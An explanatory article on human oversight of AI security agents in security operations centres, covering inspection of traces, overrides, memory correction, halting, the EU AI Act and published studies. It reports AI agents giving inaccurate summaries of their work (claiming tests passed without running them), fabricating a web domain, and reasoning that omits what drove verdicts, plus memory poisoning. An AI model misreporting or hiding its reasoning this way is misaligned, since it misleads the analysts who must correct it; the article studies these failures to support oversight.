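# Human oversight in agentic security systems: inspection, override, memory correction and halt

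## How a security agent works and where a person can intervene

Human oversight of agentic security systems means supervising and correcting AI agents that investigate suspected cyberattacks. The agents work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, examines alerts and responds to attacks. An alert is a short record that monitoring software produces when activity on a computer or network matches a known sign of attack or departs from the usual pattern. For example, a login from an unfamiliar country or a server that suddenly sends far more data than it did the week before can raise an alert.

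When an alert comes in, an analyst, the person in the SOC who examines alerts, has to gather the context and decide whether anything bad has happened. Often nothing has. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and named alert fatigue from false positives as the main recurring failure of defensive systems.

A security agent is a language model with tools and memory that takes over part of an analyst's job. It investigates alerts over several steps and may act on the result. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call the software around the model the harness; it holds the memory, tool connections, credentials and approval prompts. The harness matters at least as much for oversight as the model does because, as Shahriar and colleagues point out, an assistant and a fully autonomous agent may run on the same model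 and differ only in whether a person approves an action before it happens.

### The agent loop

Shahriar and colleagues divide an agent's work into eight stages, while Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, divide it into five. Four are enough to follow a case through a SOC: the agent perceives an alert, retrieves related memory, reasons to a verdict and stores the case. The agent plans and calls tools during the reasoning stage, sometimes many times.

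Suppose a company moves its nightly backup job to a new server. At 02:00 on the first night, the new server uploads 40 GB to an outside storage provider, and the monitoring software raises an alert. The agent reads the alert and builds a working description of the event, including the server, the amount of data, the destination and the time. The alert contains nothing about backups and no link to the change ticket in which an administrator recorded the move.

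Next the agent searches its case memory, the lasting store of past cases, verdicts and lessons. The old server's backups are recorded there as benign, but under the old server's name. The closest matches are thefts in which an intruder copied files to outside storage at night.

The agent then reasons, calling tools as it goes. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, describe an agent that calls a network flow analyser to check whether outbound traffic is covert data theft. The flow data confirm the volume and destination of the traffic, but these do not distinguish a theft from a backup. The agent can classify the activity as benign, uncertain or malicious. It chooses malicious, proposes isolating the server, and stores the case.

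Isolating the server is a containment action, a step that limits a suspected attack. Containment follows the verdict, and at this stage the agent goes from describing the company's network to changing it. Here, isolating the server would stop the backups rather than a thief. The choice is difficult even with a real intruder. Li and Zhu note that immediate isolation lowers the risk but may tell the attacker that the defenders have noticed, whereas restricting and watching the machine can reveal what the attacker is after. Shahriar and colleagues found only 6 papers on response, compared with 27 on detection. They attribute the rarity of fully autonomous response to the operational damage that quarantining a machine or cutting its network connection can do.

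In notation, let x be the alert and M the case memory. The agent retrieves a set of related cases, R(x, M), reaches a verdict v, and adds the pair to memory:

v = f(x, R(x, M))

M′ = M ∪ {(x, v)}

Here f stands for the model's reasoning and whatever its tools return. The second line makes oversight harder because, when a later alert x′ resembles x, the retrieved set R(x′, M′) will probably contain (x, v). The new verdict then depends partly on the old one, even if the old one was wrong.

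On the second night, the new server uploads its backup again. The agent searches its memory and finds an upload from the same server, to the same destination, at the same hour, recorded as a theft. By the third night it finds two such records. The findings look consistent, but they all stem from one mistake, and no new evidence has come in. A wrong benign verdict spreads in the same way and can do more harm, since it becomes a precedent for letting a real theft through. (An attacker who can write to the memory may plant such precedents, which is called memory poisoning.) Qi and colleagues warn that a minor error early in an agent's run can cascade into high-impact actions. Case memory carries the same problem from one run to the next.

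### Four controls on the loop

A person can inspect this loop, or change it by overriding a decision, correcting the agent's memory or halting the agent. Inspection depends on the trace, which records the inputs, retrieved memories, tool calls, tool results, stated reasoning and verdict of one run.

| Control | Where it acts | What the person does | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The trace | Reads how the agent reached its verdict | The verdict v, the proposed action and the memory M |
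| Override | v | Replaces the verdict or the proposed action in one case | Earlier entries in M, and the way the agent judges similar alerts |
| Memory correction | M | Adds, edits or removes stored cases and lessons, so that later searches return something different | The present verdict, and any containment action already under way |
| Halt | The next step | Stops the agent from going further | Everything the agent has already done, including isolated machines and stored cases |

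The last column matters because it is easy to use one control and expect the effect of another. Suppose an analyst overrides the verdict at 02:10 and keeps the backup server online. If the agent has already stored the case as malicious and nobody amends the entry, the same false alarm is likely to return the next night. If the analyst corrects only the memory, the agent may handle the next night's alert correctly, but the server still faces isolation tonight, so the case needs both controls. A halt would suit an agent that had started isolating one machine after another, but it is broader than a single wrong verdict requires, since the other alerts in the queue then wait for a person.

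In any of these, the analyst often contributes knowledge that the agent's data do not contain. Li and Zhu give business criticality and regulatory constraints as examples. In the backup case, the analyst may only have heard on Tuesday that the job was moving.

Builders also place automatic checks around the loop. Qi and colleagues list input filters at the perceiving stage, plan verification, permission gates and sandboxes around actions, and anomaly detection when the agent reviews its own results. Most of these work without anyone watching, but some lead to escalation, which means passing a decision from the agent to a person before it takes effect. Qi and colleagues describe a drop in the agent's confidence as one trigger for escalation, but this would miss the backup case if the agent were confidently wrong.

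### What counts as an oversight point

An oversight point is a place in the loop where a person can see what is happening and change what happens next. A screen, prompt or button qualifies if it passes three tests:

1. The person can see enough to judge the case.
2. The person has time to act before the step takes effect.
3. The person's decision can change the outcome.

A prompt that shows only "Malicious activity. Isolate server?" fails the first test. The same prompt with the full trace added fails the second test if it appears at two in the morning and expires after thirty seconds.

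Designers can fail the third test while appearing to comply. Suppose the agent erases the new server's disk, reinstalls the operating system, and then asks the analyst for approval. The analyst can read the whole trace and take all morning to decide, but no answer will restore the data. The request only notifies the analyst, so it is not a control even if the designers call it an approval step.

Isolation falls somewhere in between. An analyst who learns of it afterwards can still control some of what follows by reconnecting the server within minutes, but the backup that broke off at 02:00 may be lost for that night. Whether a late message counts as oversight therefore depends on what has become irreversible by the time it arrives. Zhu and Cai similarly call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. They also rank the authority people delegate to agents,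 from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action on live systems. A recommendation automatically meets the third test because nothing happens until a person acts, but for direct action the designer has to build in an opportunity to intervene.

Two arrangements are common. With a person *in the loop*, the agent proposes isolating the server and waits for approval. With a person *on the loop*, the agent acts without waiting, while the person supervises and can stop it. If nobody responds, the first arrangement leaves the server online, which is harmless if the upload is a backup but lets a theft continue. The second takes the server offline, which stops a theft but needlessly interrupts a backup. Neither arrangement helps much if the person accepts whatever the agent proposes, a tendency called automation bias.

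A SOC can mix the two. Li and Zhu describe "adjustable autonomy", in which the agent handles routine detection and response on its own and escalates ambiguous or high-impact cases, such as the suspected compromise of a critical system.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns some of these ideas into law for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that fit the system's risk, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state through a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation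 using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Inspection, override and halt all have a counterpart in that list, but memory correction does not. The nearest provision is in Article 15, which requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. That risk closely resembles what happened on the backup server's second night, although it is unclear whether a growing case memory counts as continued learning under the Act.

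A person on the loop can in principle satisfy Article 14, because it does not generally require approval before each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where as a rule two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had taken effect on 27 July. The law moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

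A security agent would probably not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but under Recital 55, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. An agent that sorts alerts and isolates computers fits that description, even if it works in a power company's SOC.

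The exclusion appears in a recital, which guides interpretation of the law but is not binding. Because of the word "solely", it does not cover an agent that also controls pumps or balances electrical load. Annex III also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so an agent that scores employees as possible insider threats could count as high-risk. For an ordinary SOC, Article 14 is useful mainly as a checklist rather than as a legal obligation.

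### How often published systems include a person

Two recent surveys appear to reach opposite conclusions about how common human oversight is. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, found a human in the loop in 5% of papers and a human on the loop in 8%. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of defensive agents keep a human in the loop, with 85.7% retaining an approval gate. Both teams counted research designs, which may differ from what working SOCs run.

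Part of the gap comes from the samples. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on both attack and defence, and excluded work available only as preprints. By their own lists, 34 of the 100 concern penetration testing or red-teaming (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), and only 6 connect to the alert-management and response software that a SOC uses. An attacking agent usually works in a test environment, where its mistakes don't take down production servers. The 85.7% figure covers only defensive systems, 35 of them. Of the 47 offensive systems that Shahriar and colleagues classified, 39 plan and act from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

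The samples explain only part of the gap, though. If we pool the offensive and defensive systems of Shahriar and colleagues, 38 of 82 (46%) still count as keeping an approval gate. The rest of the gap must come largely from how each team coded its papers.

Shahriar and colleagues sort systems into four levels of autonomy and treat everything below the top level as retaining an approval gate:

| Level | What the system does | Defensive systems (of 35) |
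|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recommends only | 5 |
| 1 | Assists a human operator | 15 |
| 2 | Carries out parts of a workflow, with approval required at critical points | 10 |
| 3 | Works from start to finish with little or no human involvement | 5 |

The 85.7% is better read as the share of defensive systems that stop short of full autonomy, because it includes systems that only recommend. A person can reasonably be said to remain in charge of those systems, but they take no action that a gate could hold back. Only Level 2 is defined as requiring approval. It accounts for 10 of the 35 defensive systems (29%) and 15 of the 82 defensive and offensive systems combined (18%).

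Nie and colleagues may instead undercount human involvement, because they marked a feature only where a paper explicitly describes it. They do not count an agent as having a human in the loop just because it writes a report for an analyst. A separate label, for findings that go to a person for review, covers 12% of the papers. Labels can also overlap. PentestGPT, a penetration-testing assistant, carries both the in-the-loop and on-the-loop labels because the person supervises its plan and also types the commands. Of the 100 papers, 13 carry at least one of the three labels for human involvement: in the loop, on the loop, or continuing collaboration.

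Their coding is also inconsistent. Cognitive SOC, an alert-triage system in which the analyst still makes the decisions, appears under "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". The table of workflows classes 95% of papers as fully autonomous, while the accompanying text lists 44 such papers. The 5% is therefore best treated as a low estimate, since it covers only papers that describe a required human step clearly enough for a reader to record it.

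For a SOC agent that can act, the 29% is probably the most relevant figure, though it is based on ten systems. Shahriar and colleagues add that builders who let defensive agents act generally restrict them to lower-risk work such as alert handling, triage and predefined fixes. The agent in the backup example goes further by proposing to take a production server off the network. It is at Level 2 if it waits for the analyst's answer and at Level 3 if it does not.

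## Inspection: what the analyst can see and check

An analyst deciding whether to isolate the backup server needs to know why the agent called the upload a theft. The agent can show evidence, an explanation or the whole trace. Evidence is what a tool returned, such as flow records of the upload's size, destination and time. An explanation is what the model writes about the evidence, for instance that a large transfer to outside storage at night is consistent with data theft. The trace holds every step of the run in order, including the evidence and the explanation.

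Evidence is the only thing the analyst can check without trusting the model. The analyst can run the same query on the flow analyser and compare the results. They can't test an explanation this way, because if they ask the agent whether its explanation is right, the same model writes the answer. Even when checking evidence, the analyst still has to trust the sensors, since an intruder who controls a server may have altered its logs. The model also chose which queries to run, so accurate results can still mislead the analyst if those were the wrong queries.

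### How much a summary leaves out

Analysts in a hurry will tend to read the agent's summary rather than the trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined such summaries in 5,851 sessions between software developers and coding agents. The harness logs each tool call as it happens, while the agent writes its own closing summary. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven.

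Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. Claims that no logged action supports are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported sending its changes to the shared repository, but its log ended with a status check. A security agent would do the same if it wrote "no sign of an approved change" without searching for one.

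A second model may not catch claims that the logs don't support. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model compare 99 claims with the logs, it accepted 67% of them, while a human reader accepted 36%. They also found that when an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the actions, so an analyst may be reading about the investigation the agent intended to carry out.

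In some systems the explanation cannot be the reason for the decision, because a different component writes it. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a SOC system in which a small neural network, trained by trial and error, picks each investigative step and decides when to stop, using 64 numbers that summarise the computer network around the suspicious machine. A language model then turns the result into a narrative for the analyst, which may still describe the case well.

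### What a trace must hold

A trace is good enough if an analyst who was not there can reconstruct how the agent got from the alert to the verdict. For the backup server, it might look like this:

| Part of the trace | What it contains in the backup case |
|---|---|
| Alert | 40 GB from the new server to an outside storage provider at 02:00 |
| Retrieved memories, with provenance | Four past thefts in which an intruder copied files to outside storage at night; for each, who or what wrote the entry and whether a person approved it |
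| Queries | One request for the new server's outbound traffic |
| Raw results | Flow records that confirm the volume, destination and time |
| Model and prompt version | The dated model version, its instructions and the list of tools it could call |
| Times | When the agent retrieved each memory, sent each query and reached the verdict |

The flow records fit a backup and a theft equally well. In the trace, only the old cases favour theft, so the verdict must have rested on them. The tool list also shows that none of the agent's tools can search the system that holds the change ticket for the server's move. The analyst can open that system and find the ticket in a minute or two.

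The list of the agent's tools is easy to leave out because it isn't a step in the run. Without it, the analyst can see that the agent never looked for a ticket but can't tell whether it was able to.

Provenance becomes more important on later nights, when the agent retrieves its own earlier verdicts on the same server. If the trace records that the agent wrote those entries and that nobody approved them, the analyst can see that they add no independent evidence. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes a memory that also stores the reasons for each verdict. In the paper's main setting, this was nearly as safe as checking everything again and took 37% fewer verification calls. It helps only to the extent that the system recorded those reasons.

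The trace also has to contain the results, because rerunning the case may not reproduce them. Monitoring systems delete old logs, and a vendor may update a model without changing its name. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that a model can give different answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

### Whether stated reasoning reflects what drove the verdict

Many models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. In the backup case, the agent might write that the volume and destination indicate theft when it actually based its answer on the old cases.

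Researchers often test faithfulness by planting hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged this:

faithfulness rate = switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

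Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches that written hints caused. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and Young found that a model's size was a weak predictor of its rate.

The models were least likely to acknowledge the hint that most resembled a case memory, a claim that the model had answered the same question in an earlier conversation and chosen a particular option. They acknowledged it in only 35.5% of the 650 cases where it changed their answer. A security agent that retrieves its own past verdict is in much the same position.

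However, that figure depends heavily on the judge. Young's main judge was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4. A second method, which combined word matching with a vote among three other models, gave 68.6% for the same hint. Young did not have people label the cases, so it is hard to say which figure is more accurate.

The wording of the hints probably matters too. Young followed the design of Chen and colleagues, who found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models describe such cues much more reliably than non-reasoning models. Even so, a SOC can't assume that its agent will mention a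 precedent that influenced it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what these tests measure, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model may also mention a hint only while double-checking an answer it reached some other way, so searching for the hint's words can mislead.

Another approach is to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, in a task where the right action depended on locks that changed state. Agents that received reasoning written for a slightly different history acted on it, even when it contradicted their own history, so the written reasoning did drive their actions.

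This is compatible with Young's results, because reasoning can determine an agent's next action and still omit whatever led the agent to reason that way. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) adds that agents can store unfaithful reasoning in memory, where it may influence later cases.

An agent may acknowledge an influence in its reasoning but not in its final answer. In Young's study, a rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. The answers were short partly because the questions called for a single option. Still, a SOC that stores only the agent's final message would lose most of these acknowledgements. The full reasoning may not be available to store. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied included separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which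 suggests that the products kept summaries. Newer models' reasoning isn't necessarily more useful. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability of reasoning in GPT-6 Astra.

### Testing an explanation without trusting it

Without relying on the agent's reasoning, a SOC can test whether the old thefts drove the verdict. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence for an explanation. At the first, a feature is only associated with incidents. At the second, the model depends on the feature, so changing it changes the prediction. The explanation is supported only at the third level, where this dependence is specific to the behaviour in question and survives suitable comparisons.

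That work concerns features inside a model, but the same steps can be applied to case memory. As before, let x be the alert, v the verdict and R(x, M) the retrieved cases, and let T be the old thefts among them. An engineer runs the case many times with T and many times without it, using the saved tool results, and compares how often the agent chooses malicious:

Δ = P(v = malicious | x, R(x, M)) − P(v = malicious | x, R(x, M) \ T)

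The thefts' presence in the trace shows only that they are associated with the verdict. If removing them produces a large Δ, the verdict depends on them. The engineer can then put them back and remove the same number of unrelated cases. If that has little effect, the thefts matter because of their content rather than the amount of text they add to the prompt. These tests are too slow for a single overnight alert but practical for a recurring false alarm.

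Even a faithful explanation may support a wrong verdict. *PROVEX* (2025) describes an intrusion detector that flagged rare but harmless events, including unusual activity by a maintenance process. The explanation correctly identified what had triggered the detector, which made a false alarm look justified. In the backup case, "this resembles four earlier thefts" would be a faithful explanation even though nobody is stealing anything.

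### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested Microsoft's agent with 167 professional security analysts, who each classified 25 emails as malicious or not. One group worked unaided. Another saw the agent's verdicts, short rationales and a note on its accuracy, with the emails it had flagged as malicious at the front of the queue. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two errors in each queue, one malicious email labeled benign and one harmless email labeled malicious.

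| Agent's verdict | Outcome measured | With the agent | Unaided | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly benign | Analyst missed the attack | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| Wrongly malicious | Analyst raised a false alarm | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Correctly benign | Analyst agreed | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Correctly malicious | Analyst agreed | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts recognised more harmless emails as harmless, but they missed far more of the attacks that it had called benign. Their reliance on the agent was partly reasonable, because Bono had told them that its benign verdicts were right 95% of the time and its malicious ones 80%. The backup case is a false alarm. The trial found no significant difference for false alarms, but about half the analysts got those emails wrong with or without the agent.

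The trial can't show how much of this came from the explanations, since the same group also received the verdicts, the accuracy note and the reordered queue. Bono concludes that analysts gain little by reviewing emails the agent has called benign, because they usually agree with it. But unaided analysts caught 83% of the planted attacks, so a SOC could instead give analysts a sample of those emails with the agent's verdict hidden.

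*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how the form of an explanation affects people's ability to find errors. In each of three studies, 12 people checked a web-browsing agent's work on everyday tasks. One participant believed the agent's log when it listed three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed two. In another task, the agent estimated a ticket price after failing to find it in six attempts, and only three participants noticed.

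The second study compared three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so these figures are only suggestive. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which helps explain the pattern.

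The backup agent's process would also look reasonable in a flowchart, which would show that it read the alert, searched past cases, checked the traffic and found a match. A list of its assumptions, however, could include "no approved change explains this upload (change tickets not searched)", which would point the analyst to the mistake.

In the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. A display that speeds up inspection can therefore also strengthen automation bias.

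Other results from security work are also discouraging. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues in which analysts made little use of an explanation tool and became no more accurate. It also cites an experiment by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written by a language model alone frequently left out critical details or introduced errors. Summaries the model wrote with an analyst, however, could be more readable and consistent.

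Some evidence from outside security supports displays that give people a reason to doubt the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which explaining why the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance compared with ordinary supporting explanations. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations barely changed how much people relied on the AI, but confidence levels helped them follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. Confidence levels help only if they track accuracy. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few experiments have tested how such signals affect SOC analysts' decisions, especially when a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm.

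### Designs that make checking easier

The most direct measure is to link every claim to the raw result behind it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend treating claims about outcomes separately. A claim that the agent queried the firewall needs a link to that query, while a claim that the server is compromised needs a link to the step that verified it. If no step verified the compromise, the interface can flag the claim. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) pairs each tool call with its result, which is a convenient unit for these links. It also marks the smallest set of evidence a person needs to check a consequential decision.

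Analysts also benefit from information that the agent did not select. *ContextBuddy* (2025) gave people classifying alerts historical averages, calculated without AI, to help them judge the AI's explanations. For the backup server, a chart of all company traffic to the storage provider would be useful. If the job kept its old destination, the chart would show the old server's nightly uploads stopping just as the new server's began.

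SENTINEL-RL's decision network can query endpoint monitoring, user accounts, threat intelligence or the firewall, or it can stop and issue a verdict. The software blocks a verdict until the system has corroborating evidence from at least two distinct sources. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report that 91% of the events the network flagged were real attacks (precision 0.91) and that it caught 87% of the attacks in the test data (recall 0.87). They did not test the system without the two-source rule, so the rule's contribution to these results is unknown.

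The rule's value depends on what counts as a separate source. In the backup case, the flow analyser and the firewall would both show that 40 GB left the building, but they observed the same transfer, and neither can distinguish a theft from a backup. Several entries in case memory may likewise come from one mistake. A stricter rule would require two independent sources, including at least one, such as the change-ticket system, that could have produced a different result if the activity were harmless.

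Vallabhaneni and colleagues also keep an append-only log, where the system can add records but nobody can change old ones. Each record includes the chosen action, the confidence, the cited evidence, the time and the version of the decision network, and a cryptographic signature makes tampering detectable. This protects the trace from later changes by an intruder or a staff member hiding a mistake, but the original entry may still be wrong.

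It is also unclear how the log stores the state of the network. One passage describes recording the exact state, while another mentions a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data. A hash can confirm that a saved copy is unchanged, but nobody can rebuild the network's state from it, so the SOC has to keep the copy as well.

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies wanted an overview that opened into detail. For the backup case, the overview could have three lines: the verdict, the evidence that separates theft from backup (none), and the sources the agent could not search. Each line would open the relevant part of the trace. The SOC can then log how often analysts change their initial judgement after reading an explanation, a measure used in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026). If analysts almost never do, even when the agent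 is wrong, the explanations are not helping them catch its mistakes.

### What inspection costs

The largest burden of inspection is probably reading time. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, people took an average of six and a half to nine minutes to judge one answer, depending on the type of summary, though thinking aloud slowed them down. Vallabhaneni and colleagues put the load of a standard SOC at 10,000 to 100,000 alerts a day. At six and a half minutes each, even 10,000 alerts would take about 1,080 hours, or 135 eight-hour shifts, every day, without allowing for fatigue. Analysts can therefore inspect only a small share of cases closely.

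Better tools reduce inspection time somewhat. In a study with eight people, *AgentGUI* (2026) found that a new trace viewer saved 59 seconds on questions about where the agent's time went and 74 seconds on questions about the files the agent produced. These questions only required looking things up, which is easier than noticing that something is missing. Explanations also take time to produce. SENTINEL-RL takes a median of 6.3 seconds to go from the first warning to a recommendation on the screen, and 60% of that time goes to generating the narrative with a language model.

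Storage is cheaper but not negligible. If a trace with its raw results averaged 2 MB (an invented figure), 10,000 alerts a day would produce about 7 TB a year. The SOC could discard the raw results sooner than the rest, but analysts would lose the only part they can check independently.

Raw results also contain private information, such as the text of emails, login times and the names of files that employees opened. A complete trace gathers this information in one place, even for the many people whose alerts turn out to be harmless. An append-only log makes this worse because nobody can remove a name from it. The SOC can keep personal data in a separate encrypted store and put only a reference and a hash in the log. It can then delete the data on schedule and still prove that the record existed.

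Finally, a full trace is valuable to an intruder because it shows what the team can and cannot detect. SENTINEL-RL raises an alert when one machine makes more than 25 logins within ten seconds, so an attacker who learned this could log in more slowly. The backup trace would reveal that the agent cannot check change tickets, and the memories retrieved in it would show what kinds of upload the agent compares with past thefts. The SOC should therefore store traces away from the systems the agent investigates and limit who can read them. The analyst on duty must still be able to open the full trace at 02:05, while a decision about the server is pending.

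## Override: replacing the agent's verdict

Suppose the analyst opens the trace at 02:05, sees that the agent never searched for a change ticket, and finds the ticket. The upload is a backup, so the analyst changes the alert from "malicious" to "benign". Whether this change helps the server depends on what the agent has already done and which actions the software ties to that label.

Strictly, an override replaces the agent's verdict or proposed action in one case, but people also use the word for undoing what the agent has done, or for changing how it treats similar cases in future. These are four separate acts, and each leaves something in the backup case untouched:

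| Act | Effect in the backup case | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the recorded verdict | The alert reads "benign" | An isolated server stays isolated, and case memory may still hold "malicious" |
| Cancelling a proposed action | The server stays online | The alert still reads "malicious" |
| Reversing an action already taken | The server is back on the network | The night's backup is still incomplete, and the alert and memory still hold the wrong verdict |
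| Changing the rule for future cases | Later backups raise no alarm, or a milder one | The server is still isolated tonight |

Relabelling the alert does not reconnect an isolated server, because the network equipment does not check the alert's label after carrying out the isolation command. If the agent isolated the server at 02:04, the analyst has to correct the label, reconnect the server, restart the backup and amend the agent's memory.

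Commercial tools keep these steps apart. Microsoft's guidance on false alarms in Defender for Endpoint, which detects attacks on individual computers, has separate tasks for classifying the alert, undoing actions and defining exceptions. Analysts can undo most automatic actions, such as quarantining a file, but not actions taken through Live Response, a remote command session. Palo Alto Networks' *MDE*, a scripted procedure for closing false alarms from Defender for Endpoint, also has separate steps for updating the alert, ending a computer's isolation and creating a rule for later.

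Exceptions need the most care because they stay in force after the case is closed. Microsoft warns that every exclusion lowers the level of protection. A rule that allowed all uploads to the backup's storage provider would also let a thief upload stolen data to their own account there.

When an alert's label is a single field, two people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about the label, because it can mean several things. The alert about the backup server was accurate, since 40 GB did leave the building at 02:00, but the activity was harmless. Microsoft has a category for this, "informational, expected activity", in addition to true and false positives. Rapid7 (2021), a security company, proposed recording an alert's status, malice, action and context separately, because managers, customers and the people who write detection rules need different information.

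### What analysts changed in one working SOC

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) at the University of South Florida compared an agent's draft reports with what analysts finally filed. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes their 14 months of fieldwork in a large university's SOC, where two doctoral students worked as analysts and built the agent around the team's routine. The agent gathers evidence from logs, device records and outside reputation services, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Other analysts could use it on real alerts during the last four months. The researchers coded 108 tickets (the SOC's case records) from six analysts.

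The agent's tools could only read data, so it never isolated anything. The study therefore covers changed verdicts and cancelled recommendations but not reversals.

Analysts used at least part of the draft's text in 98 tickets (91%). They kept the verdict in 72 (67%) and the recommendation in 74 (69%). The last two rates are lower because analysts often kept the investigation and changed the conclusion. In 20 tickets, they pasted the draft almost whole and changed only the recommendation.

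The direction of the changes is more informative. Some cells in this table follow by subtraction from the published totals:

| Agent's verdict | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, making 34 milder and two more severe. They changed no benign verdicts. They also struck out 34 recommendations and strengthened none, even where they made the verdict more severe. The 69% overstates how often analysts accepted proposed actions, because the 38 benign drafts proposed no action to strike out. Analysts removed the recommendation from almost half of the other 70 drafts. In two of those removals, somebody had already disabled the account or the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

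Analysts made many of the changes using knowledge that the agent could not get from its tools. Of the 26 uncertain verdicts that analysts closed as benign, 15 involved Cloudflare tunnels, which let people reach a computer inside a network from outside. Attackers also use these tunnels, so the agent marked the cases uncertain. The analysts knew that students on the university network often set them up. That is good evidence about tunnels in general but weaker evidence about any one tunnel, because an attacker's would look much the same.

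In seven tickets, the agent labelled the activity malicious and the analyst labelled it benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the agent. The alert linked to a background page about a password-stealing program, and the agent reported the program as though it were on the machine. The other six were judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had already dropped incoming traffic that matched a known attack pattern. The agent was classifying the traffic, while the analysts seem to have been judging whether anything still needed doing. Separate fields for malice and action would avoid this confusion.

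The agent initially reported tool results as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers then made the software capture a screenshot of each page it consulted. Use rose from 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four, and 90% of the later tickets kept at least some of the screenshots. Three earlier tickets are too few for a proper comparison, and the researchers also revised the agent's instructions during the period. Still, the screenshots solved a real problem, because the text-only model could invent a sentence about a lookup but could not produce a picture of the result.

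A screenshot shows that the agent looked something up, but not that the lookup was relevant. The agent looked up the password-stealing program on VirusTotal, a service that collects information about suspicious files. A genuine screenshot of that page would have made the false claim about the machine look well supported.

The agent also once made up a suspicious web domain, which appeared in neither the alert nor any tool result. The domain fitted the pattern in the alert, so the draft showed no sign of the error. The analyst found it by asking where the domain had come from. Such questions were uncommon, as analysts sent the agent a further message in only 17 of the 108 tickets and usually just accepted or discarded its work.

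Banstola and colleagues conclude that their observations ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much. The evidence supports this for uncertain and malicious verdicts, which analysts often changed. It provides little support for benign verdicts because nobody checked the tickets independently. All 38 benign verdicts may have been correct, or the analysts may have missed the same things as the agent after reading its draft.

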